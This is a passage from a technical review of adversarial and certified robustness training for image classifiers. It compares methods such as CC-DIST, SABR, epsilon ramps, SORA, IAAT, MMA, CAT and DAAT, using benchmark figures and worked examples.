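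De Palma's CC-DIST, which trains a student network to match a teacher's internal features, keeps more clean accuracy. Over six training runs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it averaged 81.59% clean and 64.43% certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues got similar results without a teacher by tuning SABR, which reached 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy, although they chose the settings on the test set. Plain IBP's clean accuracy on this benchmark is 67.49%, which is 21 points below the PGD network's 88.67%. CC-DIST and the tuned SABR reduce that gap to about 7 points.

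On TinyImageNet, one CC-DIST student had 43.78% clean accuracy and 32.30% accuracy under attack, compared with 47.18% and 34.17% for its teacher. The gap in clean accuracy is about half of AD-CERT's. At the same budget of 1/255, both gaps were wider on a harder dataset, ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, where the student had 28.17% clean accuracy and 17.87% under attack, compared with 40.30% and 25.34% for the teacher.

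Distillation has helped less at 8/255. The CC-DIST student had 55.13% clean accuracy, compared with its teacher's 78.16%, and its average certified accuracy over six runs was the same as without a teacher, within the margin of error. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limits at this budget, since SortNet certifies 40.39%. That is only about two points below the best adversarially trained CNN7's accuracy under attack, but SortNet's clean accuracy is 21 points lower than that CNN7's.

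### Whether better attacks could reverse the ranking

Accuracy under attack can only overstate robustness, so the adversarially trained networks might lead only because the attacks missed some harmful changes. The table from *CTBENCH* shows how many they would have to miss. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the MTL-IBP network's true robust accuracy lies between 64.41% and 67.69%, while the PGD network scores 72.41% under AutoAttack. The PGD network's true robust accuracy would have to be at least 4.7 points below its score to match the MTL-IBP network's, and more than 8 points below to be certainly worse. For that, AutoAttack would have to have missed harmful changes on several hundred of the 10,000 test images.

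For the ranking to reverse, the EDAC network would have to lose between 6.5 and 7.1 points at 8/255, and the PGD network would have to lose between 4.7 and 5.4 points on TinyImageNet. A reversal on these datasets is unlikely, because the stronger attack by Pan and colleagues, described earlier, lowered the scores of the leading CIFAR-10 models by at most about one point. On MNIST at 0.3, a drop of 0.4 points could reverse the ranking, so the order there is uncertain.

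Attacks probably overstate the robustness of adversarially trained networks slightly more than that of certified ones, but a gap of five points or more is hard to explain this way. Mao and colleagues used AutoAttack on the adversarially trained networks and a mix of PGD and the verifier's own search on the certified ones, and they note that the mix is slightly stronger on certified networks. They also found that, on MNIST at 0.1, EDAC leaves about three times as many unstable neurons as IBP does. More unstable neurons make the loss more jagged, so gradient attacks find the worst point less reliably.

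One experiment by De Bartolomeis and colleagues avoids the problem of attacks missing harmful changes. It lets the attacker move only along k fixed directions, so a search along each line finds the worst change almost exactly, without having to cover a high-dimensional ball. Adversarial training still beat COAP, by up to 5 points on CIFAR-10 and by much more on the spheres. This threat model is artificial, and COAP is an older method, but the result shows that adversarial training can outperform a certified defence when the evaluation is nearly exact.

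### Whether CNN7 is too small for a fair test

CNN7 has more than ten million parameters and trains on the ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The strongest adversarially trained models are far larger and use hundreds of millions of synthetic images. At 8/255, the best-ranked one keeps 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the best CNN7 results are around 42.5%. One could object that a comparison on CNN7 is weak evidence about the models people would choose.

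The objection is right, but correcting for it widens the gap. Adversarial training has gained about 31 points from model size and data together, while certified training has gained far less at this perturbation budget. SortNet's best certified accuracy with generated images is 41.78%. For the leading adversarially trained model to be no more robust than that, AutoAttack would have to overestimate its robust accuracy by 32 points.

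Certified ReLU networks have so far not benefited from size in the same way. IBP's bounds get looser with every layer, so deeper networks are harder to train and verify. Adding width works better. Kaulen and colleagues repeated their search on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with a five-layer network, narrow and wide versions of CNN7, and a nine-layer network. The wide CNN7 gave very strong trade-offs throughout, but standard CNN7 networks supplied more than half of SABR's front, especially at high certified accuracy, and two of the fronts each included a five-layer network. They mention no nine-layer network on any front. They limited verification to 300 seconds per image and warn that this may favour the smaller networks, so a longer limit might show a larger benefit from width.

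Networks with a limited Lipschitz constant do keep improving with size, but their largest gains are for small ℓ2 budgets.

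## Changing the perturbation budget as training proceeds

Dynamic-epsilon training varies the size of the training attack but does not prove that the network is robust. Its simplest form uses the same ε for every image and changes it over the epochs, usually raising it from near zero to the budget that the finished network must withstand.

### Why a full-size attack hurts early training

*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a model that has one weight θ and one training input, x = 1. The loss is ln(1 + e^(θx)), so training should push θ far below zero. An attacker who can move x by up to ε changes it to 1 + ε if θ is positive and 1 − ε if θ is negative. At θ = 0 the slope of the loss is half the attacked input, so it jumps by ε as θ crosses zero.

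| ε | Slope just below θ = 0 | Slope just above θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1.2 | −0.1 | 1.1 |

With ε = 0.6 the loss still falls as θ decreases, but more slowly. With ε = 1.2 the loss is lowest at θ = 0, where the model ignores its input, because the attacker can flip the sign of x. Liu and colleagues prove that the same happens to any linear classifier once the budget is large enough.

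Deep networks have no such simple formula, but the jump in the gradient has a general counterpart. If the ordinary loss is smooth, the gradients of the adversarial loss at two nearby settings of the weights satisfy

$$\|\nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_1)-\nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\| \;\le\; L_{\theta\theta}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| + 2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}$$

The two constants L measure how fast the gradient changes with the weights and with the input. As the two weight settings get closer, the first term on the right shrinks to zero but the second does not. A tiny change in the weights can move the worst-case input to the other side of the ε-ball, and the gradient then changes abruptly. Liu and colleagues call this gradient scattering. The second term, which bounds the size of this jump, grows in proportion to ε.

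They also tracked CIFAR-10 networks during training. In the first 2,000 weight updates, a large ε produced small gradients, and the weights hardly moved from their initial values. In the last 2,000 updates the gradients stayed large, so the weights kept shifting instead of converging. Adversarial training also tends to produce dead neurons, which output zero for every image, so perturbing the image can't change their output. If a whole layer dies, no gradient passes through it, and the network gives the same output for every image. This mostly happens in narrow networks trained with a large ε.

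The strength of the early attack matters even when ε is fixed. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, replaced ten-step PGD with a one-step attack for the first 20 of 120 epochs on CIFAR-10, and the final network was more robust. They then built a schedule that stops each image's attack sooner at the start of training and lets it run closer to convergence later.

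### Ramps

The usual remedy is a linear ramp. If t is the epoch and T the length of the ramp, then

$$\varepsilon(t)=\varepsilon_{\text{target}}\cdot\min\!\Big(\frac{t}{T},\,1\Big)$$

The table shows this for a target of 8/255 and a 40-epoch ramp. It also shows the cosine ramp that Liu and colleagues tried, which starts and ends more gently.

| Epoch | Linear ramp | Cosine ramp |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
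| 10 | 2/255 | 1.2/255 |
| 20 | 4/255 | 4/255 |
| 30 | 6/255 | 6.8/255 |
| 40 and later | 8/255 | 8/255 |

Liu and colleagues increase the perturbation budget linearly from a value below zero to one above the target, and clip it to the range between zero and the target. With a target of 8/255, a schedule from −2/255 to 10/255 over 60 epochs gives ten epochs of ordinary training, a rise over the next 40, and the full budget from epoch 50 on.

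The periodic version divides 200 epochs into three cycles, resetting both the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) and the perturbation budget after epochs 100 and 150. It saves a network at the end of each cycle, and the three networks predict together. The table compares fixed and linearly rising budgets on clean accuracy and on accuracy under the strongest single attack tested.

| Data and network | Fixed: clean | Fixed: under attack | Ramp: clean | Ramp: under attack |
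|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet, 0.4 | 98.44% | 80.42% | 98.94% | 82.95% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG, 8/255 | 71.75% | 41.35% | 76.44% | 41.61% |
| The same, three cycles | 71.67% | 43.44% | 78.12% | 44.37% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 8/255 | 81.38% | 42.74% | 81.45% | 44.31% |
| The same, three cycles | 79.00% | 49.02% | 79.74% | 49.32% |

The ramp raised the VGG network's clean accuracy by about five or six points and did little for the ResNet's. Its gains in accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 were between 0.3 and 1.6 points. The largest improvement in the table, from 42.74% to 49.02% on the ResNet, came with a fixed budget, so it was due to the learning-rate resets and to combining three networks, which also triples the computation for each prediction. Liu and colleagues state that their schedules beat a constant budget in every case, but the cosine ramp without cycles was 0.2 points worse on the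 VGG network under one attack, a difference within the noise.

On MNIST the ramp also made training work over a wider range of learning rates. Warming up the learning rate instead did not have the same effect.

Other groups' results are similarly mixed. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025) reports that one earlier study found limited gains from a linear ramp on ResNets, another found that it improved both clean and robust accuracy in vision transformers, and a third found gains only at a budget of 24/255. Outside images, *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) reports that without a linear ramp, training became erratic and both clean and robust accuracy fell.

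### Very large budgets

Raising ε gradually should matter most where training at the full budget fails. On MNIST this happens above roughly ε = 0.35, where the adversarial loss hardly falls even on the training images. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020) raised ε by 0.01 per epoch, reaching 0.4 after 40 epochs. The resulting network had 98% clean accuracy and 91% accuracy under a 200-step PGD attack at ε = 0.4. A network trained at a fixed ε of 0.3 had the same clean accuracy but only 15% accuracy under the same attack. This is a weak baseline because the network was not trained for that budget.

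The same idea failed on CIFAR-10. Shaeiri and colleagues tried linear and exponential schedules with several settings, but each network either had poor accuracy under attack or overfitted. They got better results by training a network at 8/255 and then jumping straight to 16/255 for five more epochs, which gave the second row of this table.

| Training budget | Clean | At 8/255 | At 16/255 | At 32/255 |
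|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 throughout | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

Raising the budget to 16/255 lowers clean accuracy by 12 points and raises accuracy at that budget by 14 points, while raising it to 32/255 makes the classifier unusable for ordinary purposes. Starting from an ordinarily trained network didn't help at large budgets, so the robust starting weights seem to matter.

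Shaeiri and colleagues also raised the training budget of an MNIST network from 0.3 to 0.5, and it appeared to keep 80% accuracy under attack at 0.5. It could not really be that robust, because an attacker with that budget can turn every pixel the same mid-grey, which leaves nothing to classify. A PGD attack with more, smaller steps cut the accuracy to 30%, and another variant cut it to between 14% and 20%. The network had learned to defeat the particular attack used in training. Their network for 0.4 held up under the same checks.

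### Ramps in certified training

Gradually increasing ε sometimes helps adversarial training, but IBP training has depended on it from the start. The half-width of an IBP interval is ε at the input, and each linear layer multiplies it. If three layers each widen the interval tenfold, and we ignore the ReLUs, a half-width of 8/255 (0.031) at the input becomes 31 at the output. The lower bound on the margin is then far below zero for every image. With ε = 0.1/255, the output half-width is 0.4, and the network can learn the task while keeping its intervals narrow.

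As ε rises, Gowal and colleagues' recipe also moves weight from the clean loss to the IBP loss. With a target ε of 8/255, training starts on the clean loss alone, uses ¾ clean loss and ¼ IBP loss halfway up the ramp, when ε is 4/255, and ends with equal weights at 8/255.

The original ramps lasted hundreds of epochs. In 2021, Shi and colleagues added better initial weights and a penalty that limits how wide the intervals grow, and later papers used much shorter ramps. Kaulen and colleagues used their search to set the length of the ramp and the number of warm-up epochs of ordinary training before it, allowing up to five where earlier work had used at most one.

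The best IBP networks in that search often combined a heavier weight on the clean loss with longer warm-ups and ramps than earlier papers used. SABR also did better with longer ramps on CIFAR-10, but with shorter ones on TinyImageNet. Extra warm-up epochs accounted for part of the advantage of the best MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 on CIFAR-10. These conclusions come from a statistical analysis of which settings explained the variation in accuracy across trials, which can't isolate the effect of ramp length as cleanly as an experiment that changes only the ramp.

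### Training at a larger budget than the test

The same search let ε end above the radius used for testing, which turned out to be one of the more influential settings. For IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and on TinyImageNet at 1/255, a larger training budget gave higher certified accuracy. For SABR, scaling the budget by a factor above 1 strongly affected the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy on every benchmark. On TinyImageNet, where MTL-IBP improved most on earlier results, the main changes were a scaled training budget and a smaller α. Larger training budgets probably help because a network trained to be provably safe at 2.5/255 has some margin at 2/255, which offsets part of the drop between training and test images.

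Increasing the perturbation budget during training gives a worse trade-off in adversarial training than in certified training. ReBAT, a 2023 method meant to stop robustness from declining late in training, can optionally increase the training attack from 8/255 to 10/255 after the first cut in the learning rate. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, measured this option on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network, testing at 8/255 throughout.

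| Training attack in the late epochs | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 82.09% | 50.72% |
| 10/255 | 77.57% | 50.91% |

At the best checkpoint of each run, the larger budget classifies about 19 more of the 10,000 test images correctly under AutoAttack and about 450 fewer without an attack. The trade-off is slightly less uneven at the end of training, with a gain of 0.39 points under AutoAttack and a loss of 3.23 points without an attack. Wang and Liu's method gained 0.25 points of robust accuracy but lost 3.4 points of clean accuracy, and they advise against the option.

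### Fine-tuning a network that was never robust

Most pretrained image models come from ordinary training. To get a robust classifier for a new task, a user can fine-tune such a model with PGD at the target budget. Ngnawé and colleagues tested this with six pretrained networks on five datasets. Four of the datasets contain closely related categories, such as types of aircraft, cars or dogs, and the fifth, Caltech, covers a wide variety of objects. Even at 1/255, clean accuracy was up to 14 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. At 4/255 it was at least 10 points lower, and some networks ended near chance accuracy.

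The damage seems to come early in training. In ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on the new task rises from the first epoch. With attacks at 4/255, accuracy first passed 5% around epoch 10 on Caltech, around epoch 25 on cars, and after epoch 30 on aircraft. Longer delays were correlated with worse final networks, with a correlation above 0.9.

This correlation could arise because a hard task causes both the delay and the poor result. Better evidence is that removing the delay helps. Ngnawé and colleagues fine-tune with no perturbation for the early epochs, then raise ε linearly and hold it at the target for the final epochs, a method they call Epsilon-Scheduling. The table shows their results for Swin, a vision transformer, at ε = 4/255.

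| Task | Fixed: clean | Fixed: under attack | Fixed: expected | Scheduled: clean | Scheduled: under attack | Scheduled: expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 7.7% | 4.8% | 6.1% | 73.8% | 32.0% | 53.8% |
| Cars | 60.2% | 29.7% | 44.7% | 84.7% | 43.2% | 66.4% |
| Caltech | 80.0% | 57.2% | 69.2% | 85.4% | 56.4% | 72.0% |
| Dogs | 61.9% | 26.9% | 44.2% | 72.7% | 24.3% | 48.5% |

The "expected" columns give a measure that Ngnawé and colleagues introduce, expected robustness. It is the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to the target:

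$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\text{target}}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\text{target}}} \mathrm{Acc}_\varepsilon(f)\,d\varepsilon$$

Acc is the accuracy under an attack of size ε. If accuracy fell in a straight line between the scheduled Dogs row's endpoints, 72.7% and 24.3%, the average would be halfway between them, at 48.5%. So the measure gives clean accuracy about as much weight as accuracy at the full budget.

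At 4/255 the schedule raised clean accuracy and expected robustness in all 30 combinations of network and dataset, but in nine of them it lowered accuracy under attack at the full budget, by as much as 5.3 points. Under the usual threat model those nine are losses, because an attacker who can use 4/255 has no reason to use less. Expected robustness suits someone who doesn't know how strong the attacker will be and considers every budget up to the target equally likely. On the aircraft and cars datasets, training at the fixed budget went badly and the schedule is better on every measure.

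### Letting the network's own loss set the budget

A ramp follows a timetable that someone chose before training began. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Strength-Adaptive Adversarial Training*, tie the budget to how well the network is coping. They choose a loss threshold ρ and look for a perturbation that only just reaches it:

1. If the loss on the unaltered image is already at least ρ, use the image as it is.
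2. Otherwise raise the budget from zero by a small step and run PGD within it.
3. Stop as soon as the loss reaches ρ. If it doesn't, return to step 2 until the budget reaches a maximum.

Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct class, so ρ = 1.5 means that the attack continues until this probability is at most 22%. Early in training, many images meet this condition without any attack. Later, an image might need a perturbation of 4/255, and then 10/255 once the network is more robust. The budget therefore rises as the network improves, without a schedule. Setting ρ to zero gives ordinary training, and a very large ρ gives adversarial training at the maximum budget.

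Yu and colleagues criticise a fixed budget on two grounds. One is that it leads to robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack on test images peaks and then declines as training continues. They argue that a fixed attack becomes too weak as the network becomes more robust, so the network over-learns the defence against weak attacks and loses some of its defence against strong ones.

They also object that the gap between clean and robust accuracy varies with network size, and argue that a robust network should have a small, steady gap. This goal is questionable by itself, because a network that performs badly can also have a small gap. One failed fine-tuned network in Ngnawé and colleagues' experiments had 3.1% clean accuracy and 2.5% accuracy under attack. But the budget does need to fit the network. With a budget of 40/255 on CIFAR-10, training an 18-layer network collapsed, while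 a much wider one trained normally.

The journal version, *Strength-Adaptive Adversarial Training* (2026), reports that the method avoids much of robust overfitting and substantially improves robustness over standard adversarial training. Standard adversarial training uses a fixed budget, so this comparison doesn't show that a loss threshold is better than a linear ramp, which needs no search for each image.

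Ye, Kannan and Prasanna (2024) combine a schedule with a search in *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation*. They raise a common upper limit on ε over the epochs and choose a strength for each image below that limit.

### Catastrophic overfitting in one-step training

Ten-step PGD makes training slow, so many trainers use a one-step attack called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes one gradient instead of ten and moves every colour value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. Training with FGSM risks catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD falls to nearly zero within a few epochs, and often within one. Accuracy under FGSM rises at the same time, sometimes above clean accuracy, so a trainer who monitors only the training attack will not notice the failure.

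Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, attribute this failure to the fixed step size. FGSM at 8/255 tests the network at only one distance from each image. The network can learn to classify correctly at the image and at 8/255 in the attack direction, but incorrectly at 3/255. FGSM skips over this region of errors, while PGD reaches it by taking smaller steps.

Teymourian and colleagues tested a collapsed network with FGSM steps of many sizes. Accuracy fell sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255, and it zigzagged similarly for steps in the opposite direction. They call this epsilon overfitting. Shaeiri and colleagues' MNIST network for a budget of 0.5 failed in a related way, since it resisted only the kind of attack used to train it.

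Earlier remedies added random noise to the image before the step or penalised a curved loss. SORA changes the step size according to how straight the loss is. Let g be the gradient before the step, p its sign, and g′ the gradient after the step. The slope of the loss in the direction p is ‖g‖₁ (the sum of the absolute values of g) at the start and p·g′ at the end. Their ratio v gives the step:

$$v=\frac{p\cdot g'}{\|g\|_1},\qquad \alpha^{*}=\min\Big(\alpha_{\max},\;\frac{\alpha_0}{1-v}\Big)$$

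If the loss is a straight line in this direction, v is 1 and the attack uses the largest step. If the slope halves over a step, v is 0.5, and the loss would peak at twice that step if the slope kept falling at the same rate. Teymourian and colleagues set α₀ to 0.02 and α_max to twice the budget, or 16/255. With these settings, v = 0.9 gives the maximum step of 16/255, v = 0.5 gives about 10/255, and v = 0 gives about 5/255.

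Each colour value then gets its own random step between zero and α*, added to a random start of up to 8/255. The algorithm doesn't clip the result back into the ε-ball, so a colour value can move by up to 24/255 in training, three times the tested budget. Training already computes both gradients, so they require no extra computation. SORA applies a running average of v to the next batch of images, so the step size changes over time but is not tailored to each image.

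A related early sign of collapse is a drop in the cosine similarity of g and g′, which measures how closely the two gradients point the same way. In one FGSM run, the similarity began to drop around update 3,775, some 50 updates before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, for an 18-layer network. PathMNIST is a set of medical tissue images, and ImageNet-100 is a hundred-class subset of ImageNet. N-FGSM relies on added noise, and AAER penalises adversarial examples whose loss is lower than the clean image's.

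| Method | PathMNIST | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.54% / 0.42% | 15.98% / 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 74.86% / 1.90% | 49.38% / 15.52% |
| AAER | 81.43% / 1.89% | 48.26% / 17.18% |
| SORA | 84.88% / 35.54% | 57.26% / 18.56% |

SORA was the only one of the four methods that didn't collapse on PathMNIST. On ImageNet-100, its lead under AutoAttack is small, and most of its advantage is in clean accuracy. Each method used a single configuration across all datasets, which favours a method designed to need no tuning. Teymourian and colleagues also searched for better settings for the other methods, but found none that worked on PathMNIST without a large loss elsewhere.

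Their experiments with parts of SORA removed only partly support the idea that varying the step size is the cure. On PathMNIST, the full method kept 45.56% accuracy under ten-step PGD. Accuracy was 45.35% without the random draw for each colour value and 17.23% without the rule that picks α*. On this dataset, then, the protection came mostly from choosing a suitable step size, and the random variation added almost nothing. On CIFAR-10, the rule hardly varied the step size, choosing the maximum almost throughout.

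## Giving each training example its own budget

A ramp changes ε over the epochs, but within any one epoch a blurred bird and a sharply lit truck get the same ε. Per-example methods keep a separate ε for each training image and update it as the network changes.

### The argument from overlap

Suppose a training photograph of a bird and a possible photograph of a deer differ by at most 12/255 in every colour value. The image halfway between them is within 6/255 of both, so it lies in the 8/255 ball around each. A classifier that labelled the whole ball around the bird "bird" and the whole ball around the deer "deer" would have to give that image two labels. If the deer were only 7/255 away, it would lie inside the bird's ball, and a network that labelled that whole ball "bird" would misclassify it.

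Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, attribute much of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training to such overlaps. The deer need not be in the training set, because the model loses accuracy on similar images at test time. Clear images could be trained with a budget larger than 8/255.

Balaji and colleagues offer pictures as evidence that the balls overlap. Perturbing some CIFAR-10 images by 16/255 makes them look like another class, while other images barely change. They judged this by eye on selected examples and did not estimate how many training images have the problem, so their argument shows that a fixed budget can reduce accuracy but not by how much.

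A fixed budget can also do harm without any overlap. In *CAT*, Cheng, Lei and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier on two classes of points that a line can separate with a margin of 1.75 on each side. Training with ε = 1 found a good line. With ε = 4, no line could classify every point correctly under attack, and training settled on a badly tilted one. They also found that a larger budget can make a network generalise less well even when it fits the training images. They trained a CIFAR-10 network at budgets of 0.01 and 0.03 (about 2.5/255 and 7.6/255) and attacked both versions at 0.01. Both kept over 99% accuracy under attack on the training images, but on test images the version trained at 0.01 kept 69.79% and the one trained at 0.03 kept 66.04%.

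In *One Size Does NOT Fit All*, Yang and Xu give an example where training on worst-case perturbations lowers clean accuracy. Two classes form clouds of points centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with a variance of 4 in the first coordinate and 0.25 in the second. The best classifier relies mostly on the less noisy second coordinate and misclassifies 2% of points. According to their result, training on worst-case perturbations leads to a classifier that weights both coordinates equally and misclassifies 17%. As stated, the result does not depend on ε, which can't be right at ε = 0, where robust training is ordinary training, so at best it describes large budgets.

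### How IAAT sets a budget

Balaji and colleagues call their method instance adaptive adversarial training, or IAAT. It stores one number per training image, the image's current budget.

1. For the first 5 or 10 epochs on CIFAR-10, train every image at 8/255. A new network guesses at random, so every attack would succeed and all the budgets would shrink.
2. After this warm-up, take the image's stored budget and run PGD at a slightly larger one. If the network still classifies the image correctly, choose the larger budget.
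3. If that attack succeeds, run PGD at the stored budget. If the network withstands it, choose the stored budget, and otherwise choose a slightly smaller one.
4. Move the stored budget a tenth of the way towards the chosen one.
5. Attack the image at the new stored budget and train on the result. If the network misclassifies the unaltered image, train on the unaltered image instead.

Suppose the stored budget is 8/255 and the trial step is 2/255. The table gives all budgets in units of 1/255.

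| Attack at 10 | Attack at 8 | Chosen budget | New stored budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| fails | not run | 10 | 0.9 · 8 + 0.1 · 10 = 8.2 |
| succeeds | fails | 8 | 8.0 |
| succeeds | succeeds | 6 | 0.9 · 8 + 0.1 · 6 = 7.8 |

The smoothing limits how much one lucky attack can change the budget. Balaji and colleagues used a trial step of 1.9/255 on CIFAR-10, so a budget moves by at most 0.19/255 per epoch. An image that starts at 8/255 therefore needs at least 43 epochs to reach 16/255 or fall to zero. The average budget rose to about 11/255 during training, and the spread between images kept widening.

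Each update takes one or two trial attacks in addition to the attack that produces the training image. On ImageNet, where the training attack has 30 steps, Balaji and colleagues used a 10-step attack for the trials and set a minimum budget of 4/255.

The stored budget drifts towards the largest perturbation size at which PGD still fails, which is PGD's estimate of the distance to the network's current decision boundary. That distance may have little to do with the distance to the nearest real deer. An image that any person would call a bird still gets a small budget if the network is weak around it. If PGD fails only because it searched badly, the budget grows when it shouldn't.

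### Training at the distance to the boundary

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, aim to increase that distance directly. They call it the margin, meaning a distance between images rather than a difference between class scores. Max-margin adversarial training (MMA) looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction and trains on the image with that perturbation applied. Ding and colleagues prove that lowering the loss on this perturbed image, with a suitable step size, increases the margin.

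Training with a budget larger than the margin can lower the loss while shrinking the margin. Let the loss be the best wrong class's score minus the correct class's score, so that the prediction changes where the loss crosses zero. Suppose the loss at distance δ from an image is δ − 3, which puts the margin at 3. The loss at a fixed training budget of 8 is 5. An update might change the loss function to ⅔(δ − 2), which lowers the loss at 8 to 4 but shrinks the margin to 2. If the budget is smaller than the margin, lowering the loss raises a lower bound on the margin, which is safer. Ding and colleagues take this as a reason to increase the budget gradually, since a small early budget is more likely to stay below the margin. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a network trained at a fixed 24/255 did no better than guessing, while a 50-epoch ramp to the same budget produced a working classifier.

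To find the margin, MMA runs PGD at the budget stored for the image, then does a binary search along the line from the image through the attacked point. If PGD at 8/255 fools the network, the search covers 0 to 8/255 and might stop at 5.2/255. The network trains on that point, and 5.2/255 becomes the image's starting budget next time. MMA adds no attacked copy of images whose margin already exceeds a chosen maximum, and it uses misclassified images unaltered.

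Training only at the boundary made the loss so flat around each image that PGD became worse at finding the boundary. Ding and colleagues therefore gave the loss on unaltered images a weight of one third.

They also checked whether fixed budgets neglect the difficult images. On CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 budgets, they measured the margins of 500 training images after each epoch. At the end of training, 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05, almost on the decision boundary, after PGD training at a fixed budget of 2.5, compared with 20.4% after MMA training. PGD training had also pushed some margins well past 2.5. The comparison favours MMA, because 2.5 is five times the usual ℓ2 budget, and a smaller fixed budget would probably leave fewer images with such small margins.

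### Two cheaper rules

Customized adversarial training, or CAT, removes the search. Every image starts with a budget of zero. Each time an image is used, Cheng and colleagues run PGD at its budget plus a small constant. They raise the budget by that constant if the attack fails and leave it unchanged if the attack succeeds. The same attack produces the training image, so CAT takes almost no extra time. A budget can only rise, up to a fixed maximum, whereas in IAAT it can also fall if the network gets worse at an image.

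CAT also changes the label. An image on the boundary between two classes should get 50% for each, and training it towards 100% "frog" works against a sensible boundary. Cheng and colleagues therefore soften the label in proportion to the budget:

$$\tilde y_i = (1-c\,\varepsilon_i)\,y_i + c\,\varepsilon_i\,u$$

Here y is the ordinary label, c is a constant, and u is a random set of class probabilities that add up to 1. If c·ε is 0.2, the label is 80% frog, with the other 20% spread at random over all ten classes. Cheng and colleagues found that varying the budget without softening the label did not work well. They suspect that each budget distorts the loss by a different amount when every label stays at 100%.

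IAAT, MMA and CAT all judge an image by the boundary of the network in training. Yang and Xu object that this network adapts to its own attacks, and their data-adaptive adversarial training (DAAT) uses a second classifier to set the budget. The second classifier learns only from clean images, although it reads features computed by the network in training, so it isn't fully independent. After each attack, DAAT computes how far the second classifier's highest class probability exceeds its probability for the correct class. With s for this excess and ρ for the excess that DAAT tolerates, the budget for the next epoch is

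$$\varepsilon_i^{\text{next}} = \min\Big(\varepsilon,\; \frac{\rho}{s_i}\,\varepsilon_i\Big)$$

Suppose ρ is 0.2, the budget is 8/255, and the second classifier assigns the attacked bird image a 70% probability of deer and 30% of bird. Then the excess s is 0.4, and the budget halves to 4/255. If s is 0.1 after the next attack, the budget doubles back to the cap of 8/255.

DAAT caps each image's budget at the usual fixed value, so clear images never get more than that, while difficult ones get less. When Yang and Xu raised the cap by a quarter, some attacks exceeded the usual budget, and the network became more robust but somewhat less accurate on clean images. The method also follows a schedule over epochs, raising ρ from 0.05 to 0.3.

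### Who should get the larger budget

Two recent methods turn the direction round and give larger budgets to images near the boundary.

| Method | What sets the budget | Larger budgets go to |
|---|---|---|
| IAAT, MMA, CAT | Attacks on the network in training | Images far from the boundary |
| DAAT | A classifier trained on clean images | Images whose attacked copies stay close to their class |
| Vulnerability-aware budgets, 2024 | Lead in class probability | Confidently correct images |
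| DDG, 2026 | Confidence rank within the batch | The most confident images |
| DES, 2025 | Gradient, entropy and uncertainty | Images near the boundary |
| ADES, 2025 | The same three signals, combined by a small network | Images near the boundary |

**Budgets from confidence.** Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, replace the search with a formula. If d is the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability of any other class, the budget is

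$$\varepsilon_i = e^{\alpha d_i}\cdot \tfrac{8}{255}$$

With α = 0.58, the paper's CIFAR-10 setting for standard adversarial training, an image with d = 0.9 gets a budget of 13.5/255, one exactly between two classes gets 8/255, and a misclassified one with d = −0.5 gets 6/255. The formula applies only to the last 30 of 110 epochs, after 80 epochs at 4/255.

Like IAAT, Fakorede and colleagues give larger budgets to images the network classifies confidently, but their reason is the strength of the attack. Take two classes and an attack that lowers the score margin by 2. An image that starts with a margin of 0 goes from a cross-entropy loss of 0.69 to 2.13. One that starts at 4.6, where the network gives the correct class a probability of 99%, goes from 0.01 to only 0.07, so training on the attacked image changes the network very little. A larger budget makes the attack on the confident image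 strong enough to be useful in training. Attacks do tend to raise the loss less on images that start with a low loss, but Fakorede and colleagues go too far in presenting this as a theorem about any two images with unequal losses, since an image with a high loss can lie where the loss is flat.

Their second formula measures how widely the class probabilities spread around that of the correct class, but it doesn't quite do what they intend. With ten classes and α = 0.62, an image gets a budget of 8/255 when the network gives every class equal probability, and 9.7/255 when the network is certain of a wrong class.

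*Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct test of per-example budgets, because it varied the budget of one group of images at a time. The researchers trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with one-step attacks, split each batch of 128 images into groups by confidence, and kept every group but one at 8/255. With four groups, raising the most confident group to 16/255 did no harm, but raising the least confident group caused catastrophic overfitting, the sudden loss of robustness described in the previous section. With 32 groups of four images, lowering the least confident group to 4/255 raised clean accuracy by 1.06 points, accuracy under PGD by 0.47 and accuracy under C&W, an attack on the score margin, by 0.41. Raising the budget for confident groups slightly improved robustness but sometimes lowered clean accuracy.

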